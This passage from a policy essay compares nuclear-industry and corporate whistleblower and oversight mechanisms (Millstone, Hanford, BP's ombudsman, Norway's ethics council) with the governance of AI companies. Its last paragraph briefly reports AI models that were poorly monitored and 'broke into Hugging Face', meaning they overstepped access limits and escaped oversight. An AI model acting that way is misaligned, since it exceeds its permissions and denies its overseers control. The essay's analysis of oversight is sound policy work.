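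Millstone already had an employee concerns programme, a channel outside the management line that receives, investigates and tracks staff concerns. In January 1996 the company's own reviewers concluded that it didn't work and that managers tended to punish people who raised safety problems, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996). Company reviewers had been finding much the same since 1991. Millstone had plenty of evidence about how its channel worked, unlike the decoupled organisations Meyer and Rowan described, but its managers failed to act on it.

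The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone over a ten-year period, which it took as a sign that the company's own channel had failed. Employees also believed that managers who retaliated escaped proper discipline.

### The 1996 order

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to address these problems before it restarted any of the reactors. The company had 60 days to write a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an independent overseer. The choice needed the NRC's approval, and the overseer could not use staff who had worked on the activities they would be examining. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC accepted.

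The overseer had free access to the site. At least once a quarter, it sent its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers couldn't soften them first. The company had to respond to every recommendation. If an employee didn't want to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseer had to forward it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.

To measure progress, the overseer was to survey employees, audit the company's investigations of harassment complaints, and check whether engineers had handled individual concerns quickly and correctly. It also had to compare the results with past practice. Progress would have been much easier to show by counting how many people had attended training. Officials recalled at a 1999 NRC briefing that the consultants, the company and the NRC had held about a dozen public progress meetings near the plant, starting in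 May 1997.

According to an NRC staff paper (1999), the commissioners agreed in May 1998 that the company had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. Unit 2 restarted a year later, and Northeast Utilities permanently closed Unit 1. Before the NRC lifted the order in 1999, *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (Diaz, 1999) cited seven months of sustained performance with little involvement from the consultants. Little Harbor continued its audits after that, and NRC inspectors reviewed them.

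The NRC also fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, then a record, for safety problems at Millstone. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, reported that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company. The shutdown probably mattered far more than the fine. If a closed reactor costs its owner $500,000 a day, the fine equals about four days of closure.

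A separate order also required the company to correct many engineering faults before restarting the reactors, so the order on employee concerns wasn't the only thing keeping them shut. The NRC was slow to act. Its staff had repeatedly confirmed employees' allegations and cited the company for violations, but it imposed an overseer only after years of such findings and a magazine cover story.

Millstone has since changed owners. An executive of its current owner, Dominion Energy, said in 2021 that the plant still had an employee concerns programme, "as every nuclear plant has", according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021).

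### Legal protection and differing professional opinions

NRC rules bar plant owners and their contractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern. The agency can fine a company that does, or suspend its licence, but it can't give the employee their job back. To get it back, the employee has to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. The employee and the employer each have to prove much the same things as under California's later SB 53.

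These laws protect whistleblowers' jobs but don't necessarily fix the safety problem. Brock (2013), in *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems*, observed that mediation under such laws usually covers only the person's employment. An engineer who reports a faulty pump could win compensation while the pump stays in service.

The NRC has a separate procedure for disagreement among its own staff. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

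In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should stay shut until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand stronger earthquakes from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, Peck lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

Peck got a considered answer from people who had to examine his technical argument, whereas Turner never received an evaluation of his proposal at Google. An AI company could adopt the NRC's procedure without any new law. But the NRC's managers still make the final decision, and Peck's case doesn't show how often a dissenter changes it.

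### The Hanford council

The Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium for nuclear weapons, and contractors now clean up the waste. By the early 1990s, employees who reported dangers there had fought long and expensive legal battles. In 1994, contractors, safety advocates, the state and the US Department of Energy set up a council to mediate such disputes. Brock, a public policy professor at the University of Washington, was its first chair.

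In the version Brock described in 2013, each case went to three members from the company concerned, three from organisations that represent employees, three neutral members and a neutral chair. Members had no part in the dispute. A smaller group read the documents and interviewed witnesses, then looked for a solution that dealt with both the safety problem and the employee's position. Meanwhile, the council could arrange a temporary transfer to stop the conflict getting worse.

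The council could make a recommendation only if every eligible member agreed. The company then had to carry it out, with few exceptions, but the employee could refuse it, though none had by 2013. This is a stronger commitment than Axon ever made to its board, but it is limited because any of the company's three members on the council could block a recommendation before it became binding.

Members seem to have worked together well despite this. Brock told Cascade PBS (2022) that Tom Carpenter, a lawyer who had spent years representing nuclear whistleblowers, was "one of the most constructive guys at the table".

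Nearly 100 employees contacted the first council in eight years. It accepted 40 cases and resolved them all, at an average cost of $62,000, according to a University of Washington summary of its final report. Most federal whistleblower cases cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, according to the report. By 2013, the council and its successor had received about 140 cases, accepted about half, and resolved all of those.

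The council had a 100% success rate, but it chose which cases to accept, and a case counted as resolved when both sides accepted the recommendation. Brock, who describes this record, also chaired the council. However, he says it took bitter disputes that other channels were unlikely to settle, so it doesn't seem to have picked easy cases.

The savings are plausible too. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior manager at Hanford's waste treatment plant, took his dispute to court and settled for $4.1 million (King, 2015, *Hanford Whistleblower Moving On With Life After Settling For $4.1 Million*). That is 66 times the council's average cost per case. But the settlement was exceptional, and the comparison is between a payment to one man and the cost of running a mediation.

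Brock was too optimistic about one result. The council assembled an expert panel on chemical vapours leaking from waste tanks, and a contractor adopted most of the panel's recommendations. Brock wrote that this had effectively ended years of conflict, but workers continued to fall ill. Washington State sued the Department of Energy over the vapours in 2015, and they settled in 2018.

The contractors paid for the first council, which cost about $360,000 a year. In March 2003 one of them, Fluor Hanford, withdrew and said it would spend the money on its own safety work instead. The council closed, despite its record and the state's support. In its final report, the council also complained that six chief executives had come and gone in eight years, so it repeatedly had to win over people who had never agreed to it.

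A successor, the Hanford Concerns Council, started work about two years later, but it isn't clear whether it still operates. Hanford's ordinary employee concerns programme does still operate. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024) requires its managers to be independent of line management and to have direct access to the top executive. Such rules don't guarantee that workers will trust the programme. The Hanford Advisory Board's *HAB Consensus Advice # 255* (2012) cited federal reviewers who had found that some workers feared retaliation for using it and doubted that it was anonymous.

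### BP's ombudsman

BP set up an ombudsman's office for its American business in 2006, after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and its pipelines in Alaska leaked. Congress was pressuring the company, but no law required the office, and BP paid for all of it. Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, ran it with a full-time staff of five and money to hire outside investigators, according to a report reposted by Neftegaz.RU.

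The office had received 252 concerns by 2010, 148 of them about BP's Alaska operations. The yearly number nearly quadrupled between 2006 and 2009, according to ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog Despite Rise in Employee Concerns*, citing Guardian figures. In a letter quoted in *BP Considers Ending Whistleblower Program*, Sporkin wrote that 35 of 112 complaints from Alaska concerned retaliation, and that retaliation was a particular problem among contractors. Some contractors had resisted giving his office information.

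Contractors can be in a very weak position even if an ombudsman takes their complaint seriously, because a short notice clause leaves an employer with little need to give a reason for ending the contract. Kenneth Abbott had raised concerns about engineering documents for Atlantis, one of BP's platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 the BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) wrote to him that his contract had a five-day notice clause, which the staffing firm had apparently relied on to end it.

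A week after that letter, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf and killed 11 people. BP still told the Guardian that year that it wouldn't extend the ombudsman's term beyond June 2011. The head of BP America wanted to handle complaints internally, where the company already had a reporting line called OpenTalk. But the number of people choosing the outside channel was rising, which suggests that OpenTalk was not an adequate substitute for those people, although running two channels costs more and may confuse people.

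BP could not end the work of its later monitors early without breaking an agreement with a criminal court. It pleaded guilty in 2012 to crimes that included manslaughter and obstructing Congress, and the plea agreement required it to accept two monitors for four years, one for drilling safety and one for ethics. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had also barred BP from new federal contracts, lifted the ban in 2014 in return for five years of independent audits.

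### What a rising number of reports means

The NRC treated a large number of allegations at Millstone as evidence of failure. BP's growing caseload could mean that conditions were getting worse, or that more people had come to trust the ombudsman.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells such reporting systems. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, they considered a system more active if it attracted more reports, the reports contained more information, and managers followed up more often. They then compared this activity with later lawsuits.

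NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the activity of a company's internal reporting system, meaning a system clearly busier than average, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% less money paid in settlements. If companies with an average system faced 100 lawsuits, similar companies with the more active one would face about 93.

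This is good evidence that a quiet hotline doesn't prove good conduct. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can achieve by never telling staff the hotline exists. The evidence also makes the low call rates in Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's survey look more worrying.

The study can't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both answer complaints and avoid lawsuits, and the more active firms were also older and more profitable. NAVEX had a commercial interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong. The reports cover matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which companies have their own reasons to stop, whereas a lawful weapons contract might never lead to a lawsuit, however many employees object to it.

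The 42 allegations a year at Millstone went to the regulator, often because the company hadn't resolved them. Many reports inside a company and few outside it would be a much better sign.

### Norway's Council on Ethics

Unlike these bodies, Norway's Council on Ethics has judged since 2004 whether companies should make weapons or sell to particular governments, though it judges other companies and not its own employer. It advises the central bank, Norges Bank, on which companies the country's $2.1 trillion oil fund shouldn't own. It considers both what companies make, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, and what they do, such as contributing to serious human rights abuses or corruption.

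On the council's advice, the fund excluded Boeing and BAE Systems over nuclear weapons. In 2025 it excluded the Israeli fuel company Paz for supplying settlements in the West Bank, and Mexico's state oil company Pemex over the risk of corruption.

The Council on Ethics assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025, according to its publication *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's recommendation, placed 23 under observation and decided to press another ten to change. In seven cases the bank chose observation when the council had recommended exclusion. Outsiders can count these disagreements because the recommendations and decisions were public. The bank also excluded 65 companies over coal without the council's involvement.

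In 2025 the fund's investments in Israel became a political dispute in Norway. After the fund sold its stakes in several Israeli companies and the American equipment maker Caterpillar, politicians began to worry about what else its rules might require it to sell. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, which are among the world's most valuable companies, had all supplied cloud services to the Israeli state.

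On 4 November Norway's parliament voted 85–17 to change the rules. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) described the aim as reducing the risk that the fund would be forced to sell its shares in technology giants. Supporters wanted the fund to stay a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Three days later the finance ministry brought in interim rules and appointed a committee to propose permanent ones. The committee reported on 15 October 2026.

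| | Before November 2025 | Interim rules | Committee's proposal, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the council give the bank? | A recommendation to exclude or observe a company | An assessment of the risk | An assessment of the risk |
| What can the bank do? | Exclude, observe or press for change | Press for change, or sell within its ordinary investment mandate | Press for change first, and exclude if that fails |
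| What does the public see? | Recommendations and decisions | No new risk assessments | Which companies the bank excludes, and why |
| What about makers of nuclear weapons? | Excluded | No new exclusions | Allowed if based in an allied state that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as a nuclear power |

The nuclear exception could let the fund buy shares in several American and European arms makers again, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones, Tveitdal reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026).

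The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies behind it. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that a Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy". The prime minister said the government would consult before making its own proposal, so by mid-October Norway had made no permanent decision.

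Parliament had a serious reason to intervene, because an index fund spreads its money across the whole market, and selling three of the largest companies could cost future pensioners a lot. The council has also found it hard to judge when a supplier is close enough to an abuse in wartime to share responsibility. Yet parliament had unanimously affirmed in 2021 that avoiding unethical companies was as important as making money. It suspended exclusions when they threatened to become very expensive, much as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

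The interim rules have also made it much less awkward for the bank to disregard the council. If the bank now does nothing about a company, nobody outside can tell whether the council had warned against it. The committee's proposal would restore some openness, but the council would no longer say which measure it thought right, so nobody could count cases like the seven in which the bank was more lenient than the council.

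### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors shut because the company needed its permission to run them. AI developers don't need a comparable licence from any American agency. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is less than the fine at Millstone and doesn't come with a shutdown. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order it off the market, but developers don't need its approval before a release. Officials would therefore have to build a case against a model that people were already using, whereas Millstone's owner had to prove that it had changed.

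An AI company is also harder to oversee than a nuclear plant. A reactor stays in one place, and its owner can't replace it with a slightly different one in six weeks. OpenAI shelved one model in September 2026 and released its successor in November. An overseer who reported once a quarter could miss the whole episode.

People also agree far more about nuclear accidents than about most uses of AI. Millstone's managers and engineers all wanted to avoid a meltdown, and an engineer could check the plant against the documents describing how it was supposed to work. At Hanford, company managers and campaigners could look for a solution together because both wanted a safe clean-up.

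Some AI disputes are like this. The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly wanted something their executives also had reason to want, and an outside engineer could have checked whether they were right. A Hanford-style council might well have settled that case before the models broke into Hugging Face. It would help the DeepMind employees who want Google to stop supplying two militaries much less, because Google wants the contracts and no technical investigation can show which side is right.
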